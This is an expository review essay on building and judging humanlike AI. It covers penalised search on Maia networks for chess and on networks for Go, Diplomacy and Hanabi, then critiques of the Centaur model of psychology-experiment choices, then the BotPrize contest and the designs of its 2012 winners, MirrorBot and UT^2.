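The chess experiments used the original Maia networks, each predicting players at its own level. For Go, the researchers trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014, and tested it on some 6,500 games from the next two years. They also played 1,000 games at each setting between the searching program and the same network without search, with both drawing moves at random from their policies:

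| Exploration constant | Maia 1100 accuracy | Maia 1500 accuracy | Maia 1900 accuracy | Maia 1900 win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
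| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

The accuracies have standard errors of about 0.1 points, so the gain for Maia 1100 is close to zero. The gains of 1.1 points for Maia 1900 and 0.7 points in Go are much larger than the error. As the tie to human play loosens, the win rate keeps rising, but accuracy eventually falls below that of the network alone, with the largest drop for the weakest players.

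Jacob and colleagues think search helps more with stronger players because those players calculate more. Results by time limit support this. For 1900-rated players, search added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games and about 2.2 points in games of fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move. For 1500-rated players, the gain grew from 0.2 to 0.7 points. The figures for the longest games are rough but fit the same pattern.

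Search also improved each network's predictions most for players rated above those it was trained on. So, unlike deeper search in Stockfish, search tied closely enough to human play seems to change a network's moves in roughly the same direction as people's moves change when they improve.

### Why earlier tests found that search hurts

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported the opposite in 2020. When they added ten passes of tree search to Maia, it matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often, and more passes made no difference.

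Jacob and colleagues attribute the disagreement to settings. They note that the Maia group's work had used a standard engine's parameters, which are chosen to win games. Jacob and colleagues instead tried a range of constants and found that the tighter ones help. Their table shows both effects, since search with a constant of 0.5 hurts all three Maia networks.

That explanation is probably right, but it may be incomplete. The largest loss in their table is 3.7 points, less than the smallest loss reported in 2020. A more recent result is even harder to explain by the constant alone. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) added 100 passes of search, with a constant of 1.5, to a version of Maia-2 trained further on particular players. Accuracy fell by 18.7% on average. If both studies measure results on the same scale, that constant corresponds to a λ of 0.15, almost the same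 as the 0.14 at which Maia 1900 still gained from search.

Something else must therefore differ, possibly the value that a program assigns to moves it hasn't tried yet. Jacob and colleagues call this an often-overlooked detail and use the average value of the moves already tried, while some other programs count an untried move as a loss. With only ten passes and thirty legal moves, that choice could matter a lot. The quality of the network that judges positions may also differ, and a search built on poor judgements will steer the agent away from good human moves. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations side by side.

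*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* suggests that search makes the program explore more broadly and so play more diversely, and takes the drop in accuracy as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of playing style. Accuracy does miss a lot about style, but a large drop still means that the move the program ranks first matches the person's move much less often. That is evidence that the program plays less like the person, unless some other measure shows an improvement.

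### The likelihood result depends on an extra step

Log loss is infinite if a person plays a move to which the search assigns probability zero, and visit counts can produce such zeros. With fifty passes, each move's share of visits is a multiple of about 2%, so a move that people choose 1% of the time will often get no visits. Jacob and colleagues confirm in an appendix that they could not score the visit counts directly for this reason.

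Instead they ran the search as usual, kept its estimates of Q, and solved the penalised problem for a smooth policy. Moves without any visits received the average value of the moves that had some. The results, in nats, were:

| Network | No search | Best setting | Loosest tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1500 | 1.476 | 1.465 | 1.598 |
| Maia 1900 | 1.440 | 1.418 | 1.529 |
| Go | 1.388 | 1.359 | 1.478 |

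Tang and colleagues warn that a small gain in accuracy can hide a larger one in likelihood. Here both gains are small. An improvement of 0.022 nats means that the typical probability of the human move rose by about 2%, for example from 24% to 24.5%. This is still evidence that search improved the model's predictions for less popular moves as well as its top choice. However, the scores are for a different policy from the one that played the games. The playing agent drew its moves from the visit counts and would have failed outright on log loss.

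### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time, and a player can seldom win without help from others. Jacob and colleagues used the version in which players can't send each other messages.

Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, as they do in Diplomacy, so piKL-Hedge builds on a method called Hedge. The program first takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from an imitation policy, then simulates the turn hundreds of times. After each simulation, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative set would have done against the other players' choices. The running total is that set's regret, and sets with high regret become more likely in the next simulation. The agent's policy is the average over all simulations.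 piKL-Hedge also reduces each player's utility by the penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the method leads to a quantal response equilibrium, a model from economics in which people make mistakes, but make worse ones less often. The human anchor adds information about which mistakes and habits are common.

The researchers let one agent play against six copies of the imitation policy. Equal strength would give a score of 14.3%.

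| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge without a penalty | 46.5% |

With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted the orders in 226 human games about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and it played clearly better. With λ at 0.001, it outscored the search without a penalty and predicted people about 6% better. Search without a penalty predicted people poorly even though it, too, chose only among orders that were likely under the imitation policy. Restricting a program to plausible moves is therefore not enough to make it predict people well, because it can still pick the wrong ones. Starting from human play isn't enough either. Two earlier agents trained by self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of orders, and the second had started from a human policy.

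In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, the penalised search did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone. But the penalty made the agent stronger, which it never did in the chess and Go matches. This is probably because a Diplomacy player has to predict what six others will do, and the penalty keeps the agent's predictions close to how people play. However, the opponents in this test were agents that imitated people, which favours an agent that predicts human-like play. In a mixed pool of eight kinds of agent, piKL-Hedge averaged 32.9% and the best search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

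Jacob and colleagues also prove that the agent's KL divergence from the anchor has an upper bound that shrinks as λ grows. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1, it is about 10 nats in the long run, whereas the overconfident policy in the earlier A/B/C example was only 0.22 nats from the human proportions. So the evidence that the agent stays close to human play comes from the experiments.

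### Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see their partners' cards but not their own, and rely on hints to play their cards in the right order. The best possible score is 25, and a team that makes three invalid plays scores zero. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games from a gaming website. The policy matched 63.6% of human moves, while search without a penalty matched 25.3%.

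With λ at 10, the penalised search predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation did. The λ is larger here because Hanabi scores cover a wider range. The penalised search also scored much closer to people. When two copies of each agent played together, drawing moves at random from their policies, the penalised search averaged 15.2 points and the imitation policy 8.8, compared with 15.9 for the people in the training games.

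### Matilda: engine evidence on top of Maia-3

A newer system, *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), combines human prediction and search differently. It adds a small network to the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which stays unchanged. Maia-3 lists its 16 most probable moves, Stockfish scores each of them, and the small network learns from human games how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The adjustment is zero before training, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3. The network learns how much weight to give the engine in each kind of position, so nobody has to choose a λ.

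For players rated 3000 and above, Matilda raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2% and cut log loss by 21.9%. In blitz games alone, the kind Maia-3 was trained on, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Log loss fell by 11.9% for players rated 2900 to 3000, 4.3% from 2800 to 2900, and under 1% from 2500 to 2800.

To test whether the improvement came from the engine, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores reduced log loss by 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the three rating bands above 2800. The version without them beat Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so the extra training on elite games explains little of the improvement. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave similar results.

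Carlson concludes that engine evidence matters only for players who calculate better than Maia-3 can already model. The sudden jump at 2800 is weak evidence for this, because below 2800 only the slower rapid games came with Stockfish scores. In the 2700 to 2800 band, Matilda gained 6.8% on rapid games and 0.4% on blitz. Some of that difference may arise because Maia-3 never trained on rapid games, but the missing scores are an obvious explanation for the rest. The rise within the bands above 2800 is better evidence, since all of those positions had scores. However, the results for Maia 1900 suggest that search can also help predict much weaker players.

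Undetected cheating could also make engine scores look like a good predictor of human moves. Among accounts rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the raw data came from engine accounts or players flagged for breaking the site's rules. Carlson removed all of these, but some cheats may have been missed. Two findings make cheating less likely to be the main cause of the gain. Predictions improved for 91% of the 105 players in the top band. In a version for Go, the gain was 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs existed, and a statistically indistinguishable 2.2% for games from 2025. The gain for Go amateurs was about zero, but their games were analysed with a search that used less compute, so the comparison with professionals isn't fair.

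The engine scores improved predictions most, by 41%, where Maia-3's top predicted move lost at least a pawn's worth of value and the person played Stockfish's first choice. Where people played something else, the scores made predictions slightly worse. This difference comes partly from grouping positions by the move people played, since any model that shifts probability towards the engine's move will predict better when people play it and worse when they don't. The choices of players rated above 3000 are stronger evidence. They avoided Maia-3's top predicted move 83% of the time when it failed tactically, against 35% normally, so they evidently see problems that Maia-3 does not account for.

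### Strength as a separate dimension

Matilda shows that search can improve predictions, but Carlson reports no games played by it, so its strength is unknown and can't be inferred from its accuracy. With search and an exploration constant of 1, Maia 1900 beat the version without search 92.2% of the time and was 0.6 percentage points more accurate. With a constant of 0.5, it won 94.4% of the time and was 0.8 points less accurate. A constant between the two should therefore give a program that is as accurate as Maia 1900 without search but beats it more than 90% of the time.

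Hanabi is an even clearer example, because the same imitation policy can play at two very different strengths without any change in its accuracy. It scored 8.8 points when it sampled moves from its predicted probabilities and 19.7 when it always played the most probable move, while people scored 15.9.

Per-move scores don't capture playing strength well because a few moves decide most games. Suppose a person gives away a piece once in 100 moves and a model does so once in 25. The extra blunders can lower the model's accuracy by at most three percentage points. But over a game of 40 moves, the model gives away 1.6 pieces on average and the person gives away 0.4, so the model will usually lose.

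An agent meant to play like a 1900-rated player should therefore also win and lose like one. Jacob and colleagues did not test this against people. They estimate that Maia 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below 1900. With search added, it had an 88% win rate against its own unsearched copy, which corresponds to a gain of about 350 points. That is about the right size, but the gain may not carry over to human opponents, and search could also make the agent too strong. The direct test is to let the agent play rated people and compare its rating with that of the players it imitates, as Allie's developers did. A matching rating would not be enough to show that the agent plays like a human, since a weakened Stockfish can have one too.

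## Centaur: the likelihood of human choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as a language model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. In psychology experiments, volunteers might choose between gambles, learn which of two slot machines pays better, or memorise lists. Most of these experiments have no opponents or ratings, so a model of the volunteers is judged by how well it predicts what they do. The main evidence that Centaur is human-like is therefore log-likelihood, which is a secondary score in most chess studies.

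Psych-101, the dataset built to train Centaur, contains 160 experiments transcribed by hand into plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and the participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

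Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept those parameters fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they trained to predict only the participants' responses in the transcripts. This is imitation learning, and the training reduces log loss, which is also the score in the tests.

### How the score is computed

Suppose a participant has played nine rounds of a game with two slot machines, F and J. Centaur receives the instructions, the nine choices and their payouts, and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gives J 70% and F 30%, the loss for the tenth round is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, if the participant pressed J, and 1.20 nats if they pressed F. The participant's real choice and payout are then added to the text, whatever the model predicted, and the model predicts the eleventh choice.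 This is open-loop scoring, and the final score is the average loss over all responses.

Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models from the research literature, each built for a particular kind of task. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. These are the log losses, where lower is better:

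| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A log loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the participant's choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive model on all but one of the tasks that had one. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, counted 38 such tasks out of 46, after merging experiments of the same type.

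The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, though. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, each had a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. A learning model with fixed parameters can keep track of what a person has won, but it can't adjust to how quickly that person learns. Centaur's parameters are also the same for everyone, but it can use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions during the session, which may explain some of its lead.

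### New tasks

The two-step task is the familiar task with a new cover story. In it, a participant's first choice usually leads to a particular place where they can win something. Psych-101 includes a version with spaceships that fly to planets, and the test used one with magic carpets. Centaur's lead over the cognitive model hardly shrank, so it had learned more than the wording of the spaceship story.

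The result for three slot machines is less impressive than it looks, because the cognitive model scored 0.98, which is not much better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a game with two machines and applied it unchanged to the new one. That is a fair test of transfer, but a psychologist modelling the new game would fit the model again.

Logical reasoning is the furthest from the training data, and Centaur's improvement over Llama on it is hard to interpret. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If every response was a choice among five, random guessing would score 1.61, and neither model would beat that. Fine-tuning may mostly have made the model less confident that people would pick the answer Llama itself would give.

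Centaur also predicted people well in six other kinds of experiment outside the training set, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Smaller models transferred less well in a study by Oh and Gobet, who fine-tuned fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. All fourteen predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101.

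### How repetition earns likelihood

People tend to repeat their previous choices, and a model can assign those choices a much higher likelihood by predicting repetition, without representing the task at all. For example, in a game with two buttons, button A pays off 80% of the time and button B 20%, until the odds swap without warning halfway through. A participant presses the better button in 80% of rounds and repeats the previous round's choice in 90%.

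A task model that always knows which button is better, and gives it 80%, has a log loss of

0.8 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.2) = 0.50

A repetition model that ignores the payouts, and gives 90% to whichever button the participant pressed last, has a log loss of

0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.33

Guessing scores 0.69. The repetition model's lead over the task model is larger than Centaur's average lead over the cognitive models, even though the repetition model would make the same predictions if the buttons paid nothing.

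The ranking changes when the models play by themselves. The task model presses the better button 80% of the time, as the participant does, but it switches buttons too often. The repetition model starts on a random button, stays there for ten rounds on average, and presses the better button only half the time. It predicted the participant's switch to B well because a single switch in the participant's choices was enough to change its predictions, but it has no participant's choices to follow when it plays alone.

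The repetition model's gain in likelihood is real, because people do repeat themselves and a good model of people should too. But a high likelihood is not evidence that the model has understood the game.

### Removing and altering the instructions

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in people's choices. When they removed the task and left the choice history, Centaur still predicted choices better than the cognitive models. When they removed the choice history in other tasks, Centaur predicted worse than those models.

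In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) went further on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw, did and won. In another they kept only the key presses. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

When given only the key presses, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks, even though those models had the full task. When the instructions were deleted or replaced, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But every alteration made its predictions significantly worse, so Centaur had been using some of the information they removed.

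The condition with only key presses is the best evidence for the shortcut. It shows that, on some tasks, choice history alone is enough to beat the models Centaur was compared with. But these were Centaur's four best tasks, so the result may not be typical.

Deleting the instructions shows much less. In one task, about planting trees, the transcript still described each tree's leaves and branches, the participant's decision and the resulting points. A person could work out most of the rules from a few such lines, and a model that did the same would still be using the task.

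The instruction to answer J is a strange test when the score is likelihood, because the participants never received it and went on pressing both keys. After twenty key presses, half of them on the other key, a sensible forecaster would ignore the instruction, since the person evidently isn't following it. Ignoring it is a failure only if the model is supposed to act as a participant who has just read it. The first few predictions, or a run in which Centaur generates all the choices itself, would test whether it does so much better than an average over whole transcripts.

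Oh and Gobet ran the largest test of this kind, on their own smaller models. They kept the sentence pattern and the participant's choices, but replaced the details of what people saw and won with generic words. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, by their measure, and pushed the predictions below chance. As one would hope, shuffling the trials made no difference when they were independent, but it did when earlier responses determined what came next.

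These results are strong evidence against the idea that such models use only choice history, but the 75.7% probably overstates how much they depend on the missing details. A model that only lacked information could give every option equal probability and score at chance. Scoring below chance means it made confident wrong predictions, which suggests that the odd wording also impaired its predictions. The same problem affects any test that removes part of the text, including Xie and Zhu's removal of choice history.

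The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can use task details when it has them and still get much of its lead over the cognitive models from making better use of a person's earlier choices.

### Letting Centaur play alone

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that generating behaviour is a much harder test than predicting the next choice, and they ran such closed-loop checks themselves. (They call them open-loop, as do some of their critics, although the model's own choices feed back into the text it reads.)

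The researchers began with the horizon task, a game with two slot machines in which participants have either one or six free choices left. People with more choices left try the less familiar machine more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur averaged 54.12 points per run and people averaged 52.78, both with a standard deviation of 2.9. A statistical test confirmed that the averages differed by less than 3 points. That margin is generous, because it is more than one standard deviation. An average 2.4 points above the human one would have fallen within it, despite being higher than about four in five people's scores. Centaur also explored about as much as people did.

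In the two-step task, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with people on the spread of behaviour as well as the average. Some people mostly repeat whichever choice was last rewarded, others plan ahead based on where each choice leads, and many do both. Centaur's runs covered the same range, so it does more than imitate the average participant.

They also checked whether Centaur fails where people fail. In a game about guessing how others will act, it correctly predicted humans 64% of the time and an artificial agent with matched statistics 35% of the time. People in the original study showed the same pattern.

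Namazova and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They also ran Centaur on the horizon task, where it had predicted people's choices about as well as a standard learning model. When it made its own choices, it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, and its choices did not improve over the free rounds as people's did. This is compatible with the Nature paper's result, because the two groups measured different things. A model can earn a human-like total and explore a human-like amount overall while exploring at the wrong times. The experiment was designed to reveal that timing, so the critics' measure seems more important here.

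Their second task had two options whose odds swapped halfway through, like the buttons in the example above. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well after the swap when it played alone. In some runs it never changed its choice. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, not people, so this result is stronger evidence of a gap between prediction and play than of a gap between Centaur and humans.

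The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must notice when the rule changes. Centaur was worse than a four-parameter model of the task, both at predicting students' choices and at doing the task itself. It kept using old rules after they had changed, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than the students did. Psych-101 has many experiments in which people learn from feedback, so this is a serious counterexample to the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment that can be described in words.

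### Superhuman and absurd behaviour

Human behaviour has limits that a language model doesn't share. A person can repeat back only a short string of digits, while a language model has the whole string in front of it. O'Grady (2025), reporting in *Science* on the reaction to Centaur, describes critics who objected that it recalls far too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that such behaviour is expected from a model without the basic constraints of human cognition. They report that Centaur behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when it is given absurd instructions or when simple changes are made to an experiment.

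A likelihood score would rarely reveal such failures. Researchers don't ask volunteers to memorise 200 digits, since everyone would fail, so there are no human records to score the model against. Centaur can learn how often people forget lists of the lengths they are tested on, but its training data has no examples that would teach it to forget much longer ones.

Although Centaur produces impossible reaction times when it has to generate them itself, its probabilities evidently carry information about when people hesitate. People usually respond more slowly when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues tested whether the model's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in almost four million response times, against 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. These percentages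 include variation that the statistical models attribute to stable differences within the data, such as those between participants, so the gaps between the percentages are more informative than their size.

### Prediction, explanation and simulation

High likelihood does establish that human choices contain regularities a model can use, and it can help researchers find the ones their theories miss. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. A rule proposed by the language model DeepSeek-R1 fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but it scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had missed, and used these to write a new formula with two adjustable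 parameters, which scored 71.7.

That is a success for Centaur as a tool, but it also shows why likelihood cannot identify the process behind a choice. A one-line formula and a network with 70 billion parameters predicted these people's choices equally well, and they surely don't compute their predictions in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related objection to treating replicated behaviour as a sign of human-like mechanisms. Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that passed every behavioural test might explain nothing. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they leave turning Centaur into a theory of cognition to future work.

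Oh and Gobet propose to use such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment. Eight of their models, the largest more than twenty times the size of the smallest, differed by only 0.028 nats on new participants in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of Centaur fell within the same range. As with the plateau in chess accuracy, these similar scores don't prove that the models are near the limit of how predictable people are. Oh and Gobet concede that the training method, which all the models share, could be limiting them.

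Some of Centaur's creators have since defended a narrower use of it. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) accept that such models differ from people in some ways, and cite the criticisms by Namazova's group (which included Strittmatter) and by Xie and Zhu. They argue that a simulator can still help to find good theories, because it only has to get the differences between theories right.

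They tested this with a program in which language models design experiments and Centaur answers as the participants. The program then rewrites whichever theory fits those answers worse. After 25 rounds, it had two theories of how people choose between products. On ten experiments with real people, the better theory predicted the share choosing a given product with a root-mean-square error of about 14 percentage points. The error was 33 and 40 points for two classic rules of thumb, and 13 points for theories that the same program had developed from those ten human experiments.

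The near tie with the theories built on human data is impressive, because those theories had already been shaped by the test experiments. The win over the classic rules means less, since both rules ignore how large the differences between products are. Jagadish and colleagues also chose a favourable task that closely resembled one in Psych-101. It gave no feedback and its trials were independent, so it avoided the learning and repetition that had caused problems elsewhere.

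*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) makes the bolder claim that models like Centaur can produce data "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but it too calls for continual checks against new human data. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching from Centaur to human participants once competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments become less like those in Centaur's training data.

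## BotPrize: players judging bots inside a shooting game

Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University in Australia started the BotPrize contest in 2008. Human judges played a shooting game against a mixture of people and bots. A bot's score depended only on how often the judges took it for a person, so the scoring used no records of human decisions. Hingston (2009) makes clear in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* that passing would show only that a bot could appear human, not that it was intelligent.

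The game was Unreal Tournament 2004, a first-person shooter. Each player sees a three-dimensional world through the eyes of a character and tries to kill the other characters, who return to the game after a short delay. *Assessing Believability*, by Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, points out that a chess player picks one move per turn, while a player in a shooter steers and aims continuously and often does several things a second. That gives a bot many more chances to look wrong. The game sends bots messages about who is in view, where the weapons are and who has just hit them, instead of showing them the screen.

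### Expert judges, 2008

The first contest had five judges, five bots and five human players. In each of five rounds, each judge played a ten-minute match against one bot and one person, so that every judge met every bot and every person once. The human players were computer science students of moderate skill, who competed for a small cash prize and were told to play as they normally would. Hingston disabled chat, gave every character the same appearance and a random name, and cut weapon damage to a fifth of normal so that judges had longer to watch their opponents.

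After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale. The lower four steps meant that the player was a bot, ranging from "not very humanlike" to "very humanlike", and the top step meant that the player was human. To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston set the threshold at 80% because judges could call both opponents human, or neither. If judges had been forced to choose one of the two, a person paired with another person could have expected to be chosen only 50% of the time.

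No bot passed, though two fooled two judges each and another fooled one. With the rating steps numbered from 0 to 4, the people's averages ranged from 2.8 to 4.0 and the bots' from 0.4 to 2.4, so the judges rated every person as more human, on average, than every bot. But only three of the five people passed. The judges gave the top rating to people in 17 of 25 cases and to bots in 5 of 25.

Killing more opponents didn't make a player look more human. The contest's top scorer was a bot that ranked eighth out of ten for humanness. The pass mark stayed at 80% in 2009, and MIT Technology Review's *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009) reports that none of the 15 entrants reached it.

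### What the judges went by

The judges also wrote down their reasons, and Hingston checked which kinds of reason went with correct verdicts. Judges recognised bots that got stuck on walls, failed to dodge or showed little aggression. They were nearly always right when they called a player human for being aggressive, using good tactics or adapting to the opponent. They were often wrong when they relied on skill or predictability. One judge rated a student as less human for running in perfect circles, and another found a student too fast and too perfect. Bot makers fooled judges by adding mistakes to their bots' play.

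One judge used a special move to turn invisible and suspected that opponents who could still follow him were bots. At least one of them was a person. His assumption that a person couldn't follow him was sensible, but the contest's modified software probably kept displaying his name above his head, so anyone could see where he was.

Taking part did give the judges one advantage over watching a recording, because they could experiment. Another judge found a trick, specific to that map, for getting away from bots, but the human players worked out what he was doing and found a way to counter it.

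There are only 50 ratings from five judges, which Hingston says is too few for a rigorous statistical analysis. The comments are still useful evidence of what judges believe about human play, including some mistaken beliefs.

### The judging gun

In 2010 Hingston made judging part of the game, according to *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021), which reviews the contest's rules and proposes an alternative. Every player, including the bots, carried a gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A correct tag killed the target, while a wrong one killed the player who had fired.

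For the humanness rating, each tag counted as one judgement, so a player with 14 "human" tags and 13 "bot" tags scored 14/27, or 51.9%.

Under the 2010 rules, a player who misjudged whether an opponent was a human or a bot died. This rewarded bots for looking human, as the contest intended, but it also rewarded people for looking like bots. According to Togelius and colleagues, some people tried to do so. One human player adopted a strategy built around the gun and was rated less human than every bot. The human ratings from that year are therefore a poor baseline, because they partly measure how well people can pretend to be bots.

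Judges also learned from the instant deaths whether they had been right, so they could change their methods mid-match and judge later opponents by a different standard from earlier ones. Later editions removed this feedback. As TechRaptor describes the rules from 2011, a tag did no harm, a player could reverse it at any time, and only the last tag on each opponent counted.

That removed the reward for acting like a bot, but players still had to judge opponents while fighting for points. Togelius and colleagues note that in 2010 some players concentrated on judging and others on the game. An opponent may also be on screen for only a few seconds at a time. A player who can't decide can leave an opponent untagged, so the rating doesn't record doubt.

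*Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* proposes to avoid these problems by using the forms that many online games already give players to report suspected bots. Players play as usual, and a bot that attracts fewer reports counts as more believable. This disturbs the game much less, but a player who doesn't report a bot may have taken it for a person or may not have cared enough to complain.

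### The 2012 result

Two bots won the main prize in 2012 by getting more than half of their tags as "human". The scores of the six entries come from Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, who built one of the winners, and the other figures from New Atlas' *More human than human*:

| Player | Humanness rating |
|---|---|
| Best human player | 53.3% |
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 51.9% |
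| Average of the four human players | 41.4% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| Average of the bots | 34.2% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

Some accounts give the human average as 40%, including UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* and Slashdot's announcement of the result. This is probably the same figure, loosely rounded.

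Only two of the four people scored above 50%. If 41.4% is a simple average, the other two averaged about 30%, which is lower than the third-placed bot's score.

The winners' ratings rest on very few tags. Schrum and colleagues report 23 judgements for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2, so the scores must be 12 out of 23 and 14 out of 27. If one tag on each bot had gone the other way, MirrorBot would have scored 47.8% and UT^2 48.1%, and no bot would have won. The 95% margins are about 20 and 19 points, so each bot's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low thirties to the low seventies. Even these margins are too narrow, because only a handful of people gave the tags.

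Risto Miikkulainen, who led the UT^2 team, said that the result was "not a fluke", and there is some support for this. UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest a month earlier, and the two winners together received 26 "human" tags out of 50, while the other four bots seem to have received 24 out of 96. Chance does not easily explain a difference that large, even allowing for the fact that the winners were the bots that scored best on the day. The winners probably looked more human than the other bots. The evidence that they looked more human than people is much weaker, because the 14-point margin of error on their combined score extends well below the human average.

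The pass mark had also dropped from 80% to 50%. By Hingston's original reasoning, 50% suits a contest in which the judge must choose between two players, but judges using the gun never had to make that choice. At 80%, neither the bots nor any of the people would have passed in 2012.

### How MirrorBot worked

Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian doctoral student, wrote MirrorBot to copy people during the match. The bot recorded its opponents' movements (Glavin and Madden, 2014, *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning*). When it met a player who seemed peaceful, it played that player's movements back after a short delay, with small changes so that they didn't look like a recording.

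Polceanu told TechRaptor that the bot counted a player as peaceful if they shot around it instead of at it, or used a harmless weapon. He described the effect of copying the other player as "borrowing" their humanness. In a contest where people carry a judging gun, someone who stops fighting and stands in front of another player is quite likely to be judging. If they hop or turn to test the bot, it does the same, which looks like a response.

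The rest of the bot was more conventional. It moved between points on a built-in map of the level, and Polceanu adjusted this movement to hide typical signs of a bot, such as a brief stop at each point. When shooting, it aimed at where a moving opponent was about to be. Polceanu's paper, *MirrorBot*, argues that mirroring made the bot seem more human. That is plausible, but the rating covers the whole bot, so it can't separate the effect of mirroring from that of the better disguised walking.

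MirrorBot has no model of what people do, so it would have no human behaviour to copy if it played only against other bots. It convinced people by how it reacted to them, so comparing its moves with those in recorded human games would do little to explain why it succeeded.

### How UT^2 worked

The University of Texas team entered the first contest in 2008, where its bot averaged only 0.8 out of 4. The 2012 version, UT^2, ranked its modules by priority. At each moment, the highest-ranked module whose trigger applied took control. Getting unstuck came first, then collecting important items and weapons, judging, fighting, chasing and exploring.

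Schrum and colleagues collected the paths that human players took through each level and stored them by location, leaving out any recorded with an opponent present. To get unstuck or explore, the bot replayed a human path that started nearby, and if that path ran out or failed, it switched to another. Where it had no recording, it calculated a route with an ordinary search algorithm. Getting stuck had helped give bots away in 2008, and with the recordings the bot got stuck less often and for less time.

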